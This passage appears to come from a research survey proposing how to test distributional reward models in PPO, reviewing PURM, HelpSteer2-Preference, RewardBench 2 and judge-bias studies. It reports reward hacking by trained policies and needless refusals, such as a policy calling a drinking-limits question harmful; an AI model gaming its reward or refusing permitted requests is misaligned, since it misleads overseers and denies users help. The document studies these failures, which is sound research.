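BC = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions. When both standard deviations are 1, it is 0.61 if the means differ by 2 and 0.14 if they differ by 4. The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with the other responses the policy has recently written, including responses to other prompts. The PPO reward is μ − λu.

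This measure has a serious flaw, because u depends on the mean as well as the spread. Suppose every response has a standard deviation of 1, and the means of the stored responses follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The table uses λ = 10, the value from the main experiment.

| Mean of the response | Average overlap u | Reward, μ − 10u |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.60 | −8.0 |
| 0 | 0.89 | −8.9 |
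| 2 | 0.60 | −4.0 |

All three responses have the same spread, but the average one receives the largest penalty and ends up with a lower reward than the poor one. The gap between the average and the good response grows from 2 to almost 5, which resembles the effect of lowering the KL coefficient. A hacked response with an inflated mean would receive little penalty. The effect may be weaker with PURM's actual predictions, but a measure of unreliability should not produce it. The overlap also depends on the reward offset between prompts, which comparisons don't determine.

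### Flipped labels and unfamiliar data

To test whether u responds to disagreement, Sun and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels. PURM's average uncertainty increased as the share grew to 50%, then decreased beyond that because the labels now consistently favoured the opposite responses. The uncertainty of an ensemble of five Bradley–Terry models didn't follow this pattern.

PURM's result is what a good measure of disagreement should give, but a scalar model could produce the same result. When half the labels are reversed, Bradley–Terry training doesn't favor either response, so their scores move closer together. If a tester gave every score a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the overlap would also rise until half the labels were reversed and then fall. The test therefore doesn't show that PURM's predicted standard deviations contain any information.

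To test whether the uncertainty reflects ignorance, they compared ordinary chat responses with five unfamiliar datasets: two on mathematics, one on law, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar data, while the ensemble's was about the same on everything. Again, this may be because PURM gave the unfamiliar responses similar mean rewards. The test also compared whole datasets, whereas PPO needs uncertainty estimates that show which response to a given prompt is unreliable.

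The evidence for PURM's mean reward is stronger. On RewardBench, the mean reward was more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model in all four categories. The largest difference was in reasoning, where its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 94.0% for Bradley–Terry.

### PURM in PPO

Sun and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini then compared each policy's responses to test prompts with GPT-4o's, in random order. The table gives each policy's highest win rate and the training step where it occurred. The untrained policy won 14.6% of comparisons.

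| Reward in PPO | Step of the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five Bradley–Terry models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five Bradley–Terry models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five Bradley–Terry models, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM reached the highest win rate and peaked last, though only slightly later than the ensembles. All the reported peaks are multiples of 64 steps, which suggests that Sun and colleagues evaluated the policies every 64 steps. If so, PURM peaked one evaluation later than the ensembles.

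They also tried penalty weights of 0 and 50. With no penalty, PURM performed about as well as the Bradley–Terry model, so its more accurate mean didn't noticeably improve the policy. With a weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. They appear to have chosen the weight of 10 using the same win rate they report, which gives PURM an advantage over the ensembles, whose variance penalty kept the weight from earlier work. Penalising the standard deviation instead of the overlap gave a lower win rate, as did sampling the reward from the distribution.

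Sun and colleagues give no error bars, saying that repeated experiments would be too expensive. Variation between training runs could explain why the averaged ensemble scored 2 points lower than a single Bradley–Terry model despite being the most accurate reward model on RewardBench. It might also explain part of PURM's 5.6-point lead.

The judge is another concern. A model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-4o in more than half of the comparisons, which probably reflects the judge's preferences as much as the policy's ability. The judge was instructed not to penalize responses for being long or abruptly cut off, so a policy could have won more comparisons by writing longer responses.

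Two examples illustrate the reward hacking. When asked how much alcohol a person can drink per day, the policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model replied that the question was inappropriate and potentially harmful. When asked how to get clothes for free, it lectured on ethics. The PURM policy discussed drinking limits and suggested thrift shops. Both policies were at their best checkpoints, so the Bradley–Terry model had encouraged needless refusals before its policy's win rate declined.

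### Refusals and vetoes

These examples show that a scalar reward can produce excessive refusals, but a risk-averse reward can too. Most people find a refusal unhelpful and few find it harmful, so the distribution of its scores is narrow, with low percentiles close to the mean.

Suppose everyone rates a refusal −1 on DPRM's scale, while 94% of people rate a useful answer 1 and the other 6% rate it −3. The useful answer's mean is then 0.76, and its 5th percentile is −3. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that produces both responses equally often, a policy trained on the mean would favour the useful answer by about 34 to 1. A policy trained on the 5th percentile would favour the refusal by about 55 to 1. If only 4% of people objected, the 5th percentile would be 1 and their objections would have no effect. The choice of percentile therefore determines how large a group must be for its objections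 to steer the policy away from a response.

Such a veto is valuable when the 6% have slipped discs and the answer would injure them, but much less attractive when they object on religious grounds to accurate information about contraception. The predicted distribution can be the same in both cases, so no rule based only on its shape can distinguish them.

An example from Hahami and colleagues raises a similar problem for ensembles. Eight of ten reward models give a response a high score and two give it a low one. If the scores are 2 and −2, the mean is 1.2, but the entropic risk with a coefficient of 1 is −0.46, so the response ranks below a bland one that all ten models score 0. This caution is sensible if the two low scores reflect an error in the response, but if the ten scores represent ten people, it lets two of them overrule the other eight.

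Caution has so far lowered measured performance only slightly. Using the 0.01 quantile lowered the helpfulness accuracy of mean-and-variance DPL by 2 points and left the categorical version's unchanged, and Dorka's risk-averse policy kept a similar expected reward. But neither experiment counted refusals or vague answers. Training a scalar model only on harmlessness, an extreme form of caution, gave the lowest jailbreak rate, 3.7%, but a helpfulness accuracy of 49.5%, no better than chance.

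Risk aversion also doesn't always protect minorities. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility but lowers it by 1 unit for most users. The 10th percentile of utility for mentioning it, relative to leaving it out, is therefore −1, so a risk-averse reward would train the chatbot not to mention it. A variance penalty would discourage mentioning it even more, because the large benefit to some students widens the distribution. The mean would serve these students better, provided the reward model had learned how much the grant is worth to them.

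## How should the arms be matched so that only the reward model differs?

Replacing a scalar reward model with a distributional one usually changes several things at once. Li and colleagues' DPRM, for example, differed from its Bradley–Terry baseline in both its output and its labels, which were richer. To separate such effects, the experiment should use a series of arms, each changing one thing from the arm before. All the arms use the same annotators, base models and PPO settings, and the main comparison is at equal KL distance from the starting model.

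### Six arms

| Arm | Reward that PPO receives | What the arm tests | Result that counts against the distributional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | Bradley–Terry score trained on majority votes | Common practice | – |
| Mean-rating | Scalar score trained to predict the average rating | Richer labels | This arm already achieves most of the total gain |
| Distributional mean | Mean of the predicted distribution | Distributional output and loss | No improvement on mean-rating |
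| Risk-averse | Average of the worst 20% of predicted ratings | Use of the spread | As many badly rated responses as with the distributional mean |
| Shuffled-penalty | Mean minus another response's penalty | Whether the spread fits the response | Results as good as risk-averse |
| Ensemble | Average of several scalar scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation | Whether a scalar method does the same job | Results as good as risk-averse |

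The mean-rating arm matters most because it gives a scalar model the same information as the distributional one. If the distributional model learns from comparisons, as DPL does, the matching scalar model should use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each response. If three of four annotators choose a response, training on a hard label keeps pushing the two scores apart, while training on a soft label settles at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Training on the four votes separately gives the same average loss as the soft label, so this arm needs no new method, but it does need the individual votes, which a majority label discards.

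The distributional-mean and risk-averse arms share one trained reward model and differ only in how they reduce its predicted distribution to a single number. If the distributional-mean arm beats the mean-rating arm, the distributional loss has produced better estimates of the average. Only the risk-averse arm tests whether using the spread helps.

The shuffled-penalty arm works like a placebo. The penalty is the mean reward minus the risk-averse reward. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the trainer gives each response the penalty computed for another response to that prompt. In the earlier example, everyone rates response A at 0.5, so its penalty is zero. Response B has a mean of 0.6, but its worst 20% of ratings average −1, so its penalty is 1.6. If the trainer swaps the penalties, A's reward becomes −1.1 and B's becomes 0.6.

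Over many samples, every response to a prompt receives the same average penalty, so the shuffled rewards favour the same responses as the mean, but with more noise. The shuffled arm tests whether noise or larger differences between rewards explain the gain. A second version can shuffle penalties only among responses of similar length. If it matches the risk-averse arm, the spread was probably acting as a length penalty.

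To match the distributional model's computing budget, the ensemble should consist of several small scoring heads on one shared network, trained on average ratings, instead of separate reward models. *RewardUQ* also penalises each head for moving far from its random starting weights, which keeps the heads from becoming too similar. The multiplier on the standard deviation should be set so that the average penalty is as large as in the risk-averse arm.

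### A precedent: HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared Bradley–Terry training with regression, which predicts ratings directly. Earlier comparisons had used different data for the two methods. In this one, the same annotators rated both responses to a prompt on a five-point scale and then stated which was better and by how much. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

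| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, choices only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Strength-weighted Bradley–Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

Regression beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training by 1.5 points, but most of this lead disappeared once the Bradley–Terry loss was weighted by strength of preference, so that a "much better" judgment counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters less than whether it uses all the information in the labels. A distributional model could easily show a similar lead over a baseline trained only on which response was preferred.

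*HelpSteer2-Preference* did not match its arms perfectly. Its appendix reports that the regression models made two passes over the data and the Bradley–Terry models made only one, because they overfit on a second. This is reasonable if each method gets the number of passes that suits it. A bigger concern is that the researchers chose checkpoints by RewardBench score and then reported those same scores, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

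They also removed much of the disagreement that a distributional model needs. For each pair of responses, they kept the three most similar judgments, then discarded pairs on which even these differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Putting the widely disputed pairs back lowered RewardBench accuracy from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotator's judgment lowered it to 92.3. RewardBench has one correct answer per pair, so a reward model gets no credit for representing a minority view.

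The PPO results are harder to interpret. A policy trained with the best reward model won 58.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 49.3% for one trained with an older regression model. But the two reward models had different training data and base models, and only the better policy benefited from a second round of PPO. With the best reward model, replacing PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, raised the win rate to 85.0%. A small difference in the reinforcement learning setup could therefore outweigh the effect of changing the reward model.

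### Closer comparisons

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained scalar and distributional reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data with several annotators per pair. They measured each model's accuracy against every annotator's choice and its AUROC for identifying pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. AUROC here is the chance that the model ranks a disputed pair above an undisputed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

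| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Disagreement AUROC, MultiPref | Disagreement AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, DPL's loss | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |

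Models trained with the new loss identified disputed pairs better than the scalar models did, but their mean rewards were no more accurate than the scores of models trained on majority votes. The new loss also used ties and strength of preference, which the Bradley–Terry models did not use, so richer labels may explain some of the improvement in identifying disputed pairs.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, come closest to running the ladder with PPO. They compared Bradley–Terry models trained on hard and soft labels, a mean-and-variance model trained on the same soft labels, and their own method. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for three sizes of Llama model trained on MultiPref.

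| Reward model | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, hard labels | 58.6 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Mean and variance | 48.1 | 73.2 | 78.3 |
| Mean and variance with Skywork anchors | 67.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

The mean-and-variance model beat the soft-label scalar model at every size on MultiPref, but with 1 billion parameters it did worse on the three other datasets. The distributional output therefore had no consistent benefit.

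Anchors address a real weakness of learning from comparisons, which leave the scale of the distribution undetermined. An anchor label records whether a response's utility exceeds a fixed threshold. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, the standard deviation and mean must be

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and μ = τ₁ + s·Φ⁻¹(q₁).

With thresholds of 0 and 1, for example, probabilities of 84% and 50% imply a mean and a standard deviation of about 1.

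In the experiments, however, the anchors came from outside models, either Skywork's reward model or a DeepSeek language model acting as a judge. The baseline that relied on Skywork alone scored 93.1 on RewardBench, well above every model in the table. Learning from a stronger model could therefore account for the whole improvement. The experiments did not include the control needed to test this, a scalar model trained on the same anchors. Each source also gave only one score per response, so the anchors contain no information about disagreement between people.

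Fang and colleagues then trained a policy with 1 billion parameters and scored its responses with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. The policies trained with the hard-label and mean-and-variance models soon got worse because of reward hacking, while the anchored models gave stable results. These results seem to favour soft labels over an unanchored distribution, but the policies that got worse may have done so sooner simply because they moved further from the reference policy. All the policies had the same KL coefficient, 0.02, and the listed PPO settings include no rescaling of rewards. The hard-label model produced wider score gaps than the soft-label one, which makes the same KL penalty relatively weaker.

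### Data with several raters per response

This comparison requires repeated ratings of each pair. With only one vote per pair, hard and soft labels are identical, and nobody can check whether a predicted spread matches real disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) accordingly uses only datasets in which at least two independent annotators evaluated every response.

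| Dataset | Size | Raters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | Four people per pair, two of them experts | Overall judgments are comparisons, so they set no scale |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs | Three to five people, who rated each response | Little disagreement about safety |
| HelpSteer3 | About 20,000 pairs in Fang and colleagues' version | Several people per pair | Comparisons again |
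| PersonalLLM | About eight responses per prompt | Ten reward models | No human raters |

The original HelpSteer dataset has one annotator per response. PRISM records who gave each rating, but each response normally has only one rater because participants rated responses in their own conversations. PRISM suits research on personalised reward models better than this comparison.

HelpSteer2 is the best starting point because it has both ratings and comparisons. The standard release leaves out the most disputed examples, but Zhang and colleagues published the individual annotations, including those for the omitted examples. Fang and colleagues' method for making soft labels has a similar problem because it drops pairs with tied votes.

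HelpSteer2 is less suitable for testing whether a risk-averse reward reduces harm. In samples of disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that differences in length contributed to 44% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and differences in format to 32%. None of the sampled HelpSteer2 disagreements concerned safety, compared with 16% in MultiPref. A risk-averse reward trained on HelpSteer2 would mostly discourage lengths and formats that some people dislike. MultiPref has more relevant disagreements but lacks overall ratings on a fixed scale, so a serious test of harm reduction probably needs new ratings.

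### Spending a fixed labelling budget

More ratings per response mean fewer responses. Suppose a laboratory can afford B ratings and wants to estimate the average rating for a certain kind of response. Let T be the variance between responses of that kind and D the variance between people rating the same response. With k ratings each, the laboratory can cover B/k responses, and the variance of its estimate is

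(T + D/k) / (B/k) = (kT + D) / B.

The variance is lowest at k = 1. If T and D are equal, collecting three ratings per response instead of one doubles it. A laboratory that cares only about average quality should therefore rate as many different responses as possible.

Single ratings can't separate T from D, so measuring disagreement takes at least two ratings per response. A sensible compromise is two or three per training response and more per response in a smaller test set. With 30,000 ratings, a laboratory could rate 12,500 training responses twice and 1,000 test responses five times.

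The comparison should also include the simplest alternative, spending the same money on more pairs with one label each. This is easy to simulate with MultiPref. One reward model learns from 2,500 pairs with all four votes, and another from 10,000 pairs with one vote each. *ResponseRank* (2025) already samples one of the four votes at random to imitate ordinary data collection. If the second model leads to an equally good policy, the extra votes on each pair weren't worth their cost.

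The choice of pairs also affects the reward model. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The improvement was large when the responses to each prompt were very similar. However, a reward model supplied the labels, and people may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of code. Ratings also put responses to different prompts on a common scale, without asking people to compare them directly.

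### Holding PPO equal

Every arm should use the same starting policy, prompts, prompt order, sampling temperature, maximum response length, batch size and number of generated responses. *DDO-RM* (Zhang et al.) sets a similar standard for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, requiring the same reward model, the same prompts and a matched generation budget.

Wang and colleagues followed the common practice of initializing the critic from the reward model, which would give each arm a different critic. A distributional model may also lack a single-output layer to copy, so the software might start that critic from random weights without anyone noticing.

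Copying the critic from the reward model also copies its scale, which can cause trouble. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response scoring −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A critic copied from this model might start by predicting −15. If the trainer has rescaled rewards to centre on zero, an average response then appears 15 points better than expected. To avoid this, every arm can start with an identical copy of one critic, such as the starting policy with a new output layer, and train it for a fixed number of steps before the policy changes. Wang and colleagues used 30 steps.

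The arms' rewards need a common scale, because a reward model with more widely spread scores weakens the KL penalty. To find each arm's scale, the experimenter samples eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy, scores them with that arm's reward model, subtracts each prompt's average score, and calculates the standard deviation of what remains. Each arm then divides its rewards by its own standard deviation. This is better than standardising over the whole dataset, where some of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect the optimal policy. The divisor should stay fixed during training, with any automatic reward scaling switched off, because otherwise the scale would change as the policy does.

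Each arm should get the same number of tuning runs, because PPO is sensitive to its settings. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, searched over five learning rates, five KL coefficients and three batch sizes, or 75 possible combinations. Choosing a risk rule counts as tuning too. If all settings are equally good and chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten trials will be about 1.5 points above average and the best of three about 0.8. The arm with more trials would then appear 0.7 points better. Repeating the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this advantage.

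### Why a more accurate reward model may train a worse policy

A reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it trains a policy, so the comparison should include PPO training. Comparing the reward models alone would take less compute, and *RewardUQ* does this to keep PPO's many other influences out of the results.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, while policy gradient methods such as PPO also depend on how far apart the scores are. If a policy's likely responses all receive nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. They measure this spread with reward variance, the variance of r(x,y) across the responses y that the policy generates for prompt x. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward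 by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound by 10.

Reward variance measures how much rewards differ between responses, whereas the spread that a distributional model predicts describes the ratings of one response. In the example of A and B, B's ratings have a variance of 1.44. If the policy writes A and B equally often and PPO receives their means, 0.5 and 0.6, the reward variance is 0.0025. If PPO instead receives the average of the worst 20% of each response's ratings, the rewards are 0.5 and −1 and the reward variance is 0.56. A risk-averse arm might learn faster just because its rewards are further apart, which is another reason to standardise them.

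To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models, treating another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They varied how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own responses, and put all the rewards on a common scale. They also built a reward that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar scores.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
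|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with low variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward and shouldn't be taken as evidence that accuracy does harm. An average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

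Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because policies trained with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. Another experiment used four public reward models. The least accurate had the highest reward variance, and training raised its score the most, but it didn't produce the best policy. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so a ranking found with one base model may not hold for another.

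Razin and colleagues used RLOO and GRPO instead of PPO, although their theory covers policy gradients in general. Their results are a reason to be cautious about replacing PPO with best-of-N selection, which takes much less compute. Best-of-N selection with a perfectly accurate reward model always returns the best candidate, however close together the scores are. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the two Bradley–Terry models and the unanchored distributional model performed similarly in best-of-N selection but differently under PPO.

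### Equal KL distance and equal steps

Comparing policies after the same number of PPO steps favours reward models that move the policy quickly. Comparing them at the same KL divergence from the starting model shows which reward model improves the policy more for the same amount of change. The two comparisons can rank reward models differently. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence, even though accuracy alone didn't make training fast.

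A test of what the distribution contributes should mainly compare the arms at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. Researchers can save checkpoints throughout training and estimate each one's KL divergence by averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over its responses to the same held-out prompts. They can then compare the checkpoints nearest to a few KL values chosen in advance. They should also report results at equal steps, because a reward that needs more training takes more compute to use.

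Two policies at the same KL distance from the reference model can still differ in other ways. One may write longer responses while the other makes fewer mistakes, so response length needs a separate check.

### A protocol for a small laboratory

Fang and colleagues ran their experiments on four 80 GB GPUs, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, 3-billion-parameter reward models and 20,000 PPO prompts. A laboratory with similar equipment could use the following procedure.

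1. **Write down the test.** Before training, choose the main outcome, the KL distances and the smallest difference that would matter. For the risk-averse arm, the outcome should include how often people rate a response very badly.
2. **Prepare the data.** Use HelpSteer2 with every annotator's ratings, including disputed examples. Divide it by prompt into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Add new ratings if the question concerns harm.
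3. **Train the reward models.** Start them all from the same checkpoint. Train the hard-label model on majority choices, the mean-rating model and ensemble heads on average ratings, and the distributional model on the share of people who gave each of the five ratings. Use cross-entropy for the distribution and squared error for the averages. Train each model with three random seeds.
4. **Test the distribution.** Check whether responses with a wider predicted spread have more varied ratings in the test set. If they don't, skip the risk-averse arm.
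5. **Fix the reward rules.** Use the average of the worst 20% of predicted ratings for the risk-averse arm, and don't change this after seeing PPO results. Calculate each arm's scaling constant from the starting policy's responses.
6. **Prepare PPO.** Give every arm the same starting policy and critic. Have the policy write four responses per prompt in all arms, since the shuffled-penalty arm needs several.
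7. **Tune equally.** Allow each arm six trial runs, covering three KL coefficients and two learning rates. Choose the settings with the tuning prompts and a judge that is not one of the reward models.
8. **Run the comparison.** Train each arm three times with new PPO seeds, using a different reward-model seed each time. This takes 18 runs for all six arms. With less computing power, keep mean-rating, distributional mean, risk-averse and shuffled-penalty, which takes 12.
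9. **Compare the policies.** Select checkpoints at the chosen KL distances and collect blind ratings of their responses from people who didn't label the training data. Report response length, refusals and results at equal steps as well.
10. **Interpret the arms in order.** Credit the distributional loss only with an improvement over mean-rating. Credit the predicted spread only if the risk-averse arm beats both the distributional mean and the shuffled penalty. If the ensemble does equally well, report that a scalar method achieved the same result.

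## How should results be measured and compared across base models?

Each claim about a distributional reward model should be tested with its own outcome measure. For a claim about harm, this could be the share of very bad ratings. The judges should be people who did not label the training data, or a language model from a family that was not used for labelling. The comparison also needs several base models, because a poor match between reward model and policy can affect the results more than the choice of method. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved a policy under PPO when the policy was built on a different base model.

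### An outcome for each claim

| Claimed gain | Main outcome |
|---|---|
| Broad appeal | Average rating, and win rate against the scalar arm |
| Better service to minorities | Average rating in the worst-served group |
| Less harm | Average of the lowest 5% of ratings, and share of ratings at the bottom of the scale |
| Less reward hacking | Independent score at each KL distance from the starting policy |
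| Side effects, whatever the claim | Refusal rate and response length |

Average rating and win rate can favour different policies, so both belong in the results.

The worst-served group's satisfaction is hard to measure because the lowest of several noisy averages is usually too low. If five groups are equally satisfied and each group's average has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest average will be about 2.3 points below the true value by chance. Researchers can keep this error similar across arms by naming the groups in advance and using the same number of raters from each group in every arm. They can also use half the ratings to identify the worst-served group and the other half to estimate its average.

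On a coarse scale, the average of the lowest 5% of ratings can stay the same even when low ratings become less common. For example, if 8% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 are 1 in the scalar arm and 5% are 1 in the distributional arm, that average is exactly 1 in both. The share of ratings equal to 1 does show the difference, but detecting it reliably takes about 1,060 independent ratings per arm.

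For reward hacking, plotting the independent score against KL distance, as in the over-optimisation experiments, shows whether one arm peaks later or higher.

Refusals need separate counts for harmful and harmless prompts, because extra refusals are an improvement only on harmful ones.

Length can be controlled with a logistic regression:

log-odds of winning = a + b · (difference in length).

Suppose the log-odds that the new policy's response wins a comparison are 0.1, plus 0.4 for every 100 tokens by which it is longer than the other response. If the new policy's responses are 100 tokens longer, it wins about 62% of comparisons, but its predicted win rate at equal length is 52.5%. Both figures are worth reporting because longer responses are sometimes better, when the extra length adds useful information.

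### Who may judge?

Language models are much cheaper judges than people, but they can favour text from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another's responses to 194 prompts. The researchers compared how different judges treated the same responses, to separate bias from differences in quality, since Qwen's responses were the best. Qwen judges gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. All four families favoured their own responses, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

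Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

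A judge's bias toward its own model family should mostly cancel in a comparison between arms, because both policies start from the same base model. If a Qwen judge gives higher scores to Qwen's style, it will do so for both policies. The bias does not cancel if the judge also supplied the labels for only one arm.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by training two copies of a student model, each on data from a different language model, and then using those language models as judges. Its score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student 60% and the other gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average.

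| Relation between judge and data source | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, supplying only preference labels | 5.2% |

In the first three rows, the students were trained to imitate responses written by the data source. The setup in the last row, direct preference optimization, is closer to that of DPRM, whose labeller rated responses without writing them. A score of 5.2% would raise a 50% win rate to about 52.6%, enough to create a small apparent gain. The effect was strongest on subjective questions and in small students, both common in this field. Nobody has measured it for PPO with a learned reward model.

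Response order is a larger problem for weak judges. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Randomising the order prevents this bias from favouring either arm, but the bias still makes real differences look smaller. If a judge picks the first response regardless of quality half the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, and detecting it takes about 780 prompts instead of 190. Asking for a verdict in both orders identifies the unreliable verdicts, since they reverse, and these can be counted as ties.

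Two checks on the judge take little work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see whether the judge gives them equal win rates, as it should. The second check is to have people judge a few hundred of the same pairs. The four-family panel agreed with human consensus on only 57.1% of 266 pairs, while always giving the most common verdict would have scored 42.1%. Newer judges are probably better, but if people and the judge disagree about which arm is better, the human result should count.

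### Do reward model benchmarks predict the result?

On most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the correct response from four. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on the benchmark and results in best-of-16 selection.

The PPO results were different. The PPO runs used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The scores in the best-of-16 column come from a different set of tasks, so they can be compared only with each other.

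| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the same lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine reward models from the policy's lineage differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points after PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at selecting responses, yet PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but they did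 not show that this caused the poor PPO results.

RewardBench 2 scores are useful for ruling out a bad reward model, but not for choosing between two decent ones. If a distributional model beats a scalar one by 3 points on the benchmark, PPO may well produce equally good policies with either.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with three runs of each combination. Like Razin and colleagues, they used RLOO and treated ArmoRM as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

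Shang and colleagues' theory explains why some reward model errors do no damage. If a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average, training still makes both less likely. An error can even help, as it did in a simulation where the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, the policy first settled on it and took a long time to move to the best one. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 removed this delay. Shang and colleagues therefore propose an accuracy measure that ignores misrankings when the rejected response scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

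Other studies have similar findings. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) trained two Qwen3-8B policies, each with a different reward model. The reward models had similar benchmark scores, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised rewards partly by making responses longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Such a benchmark would be useful for screening reward models before the main experiment.

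### Choosing the base models

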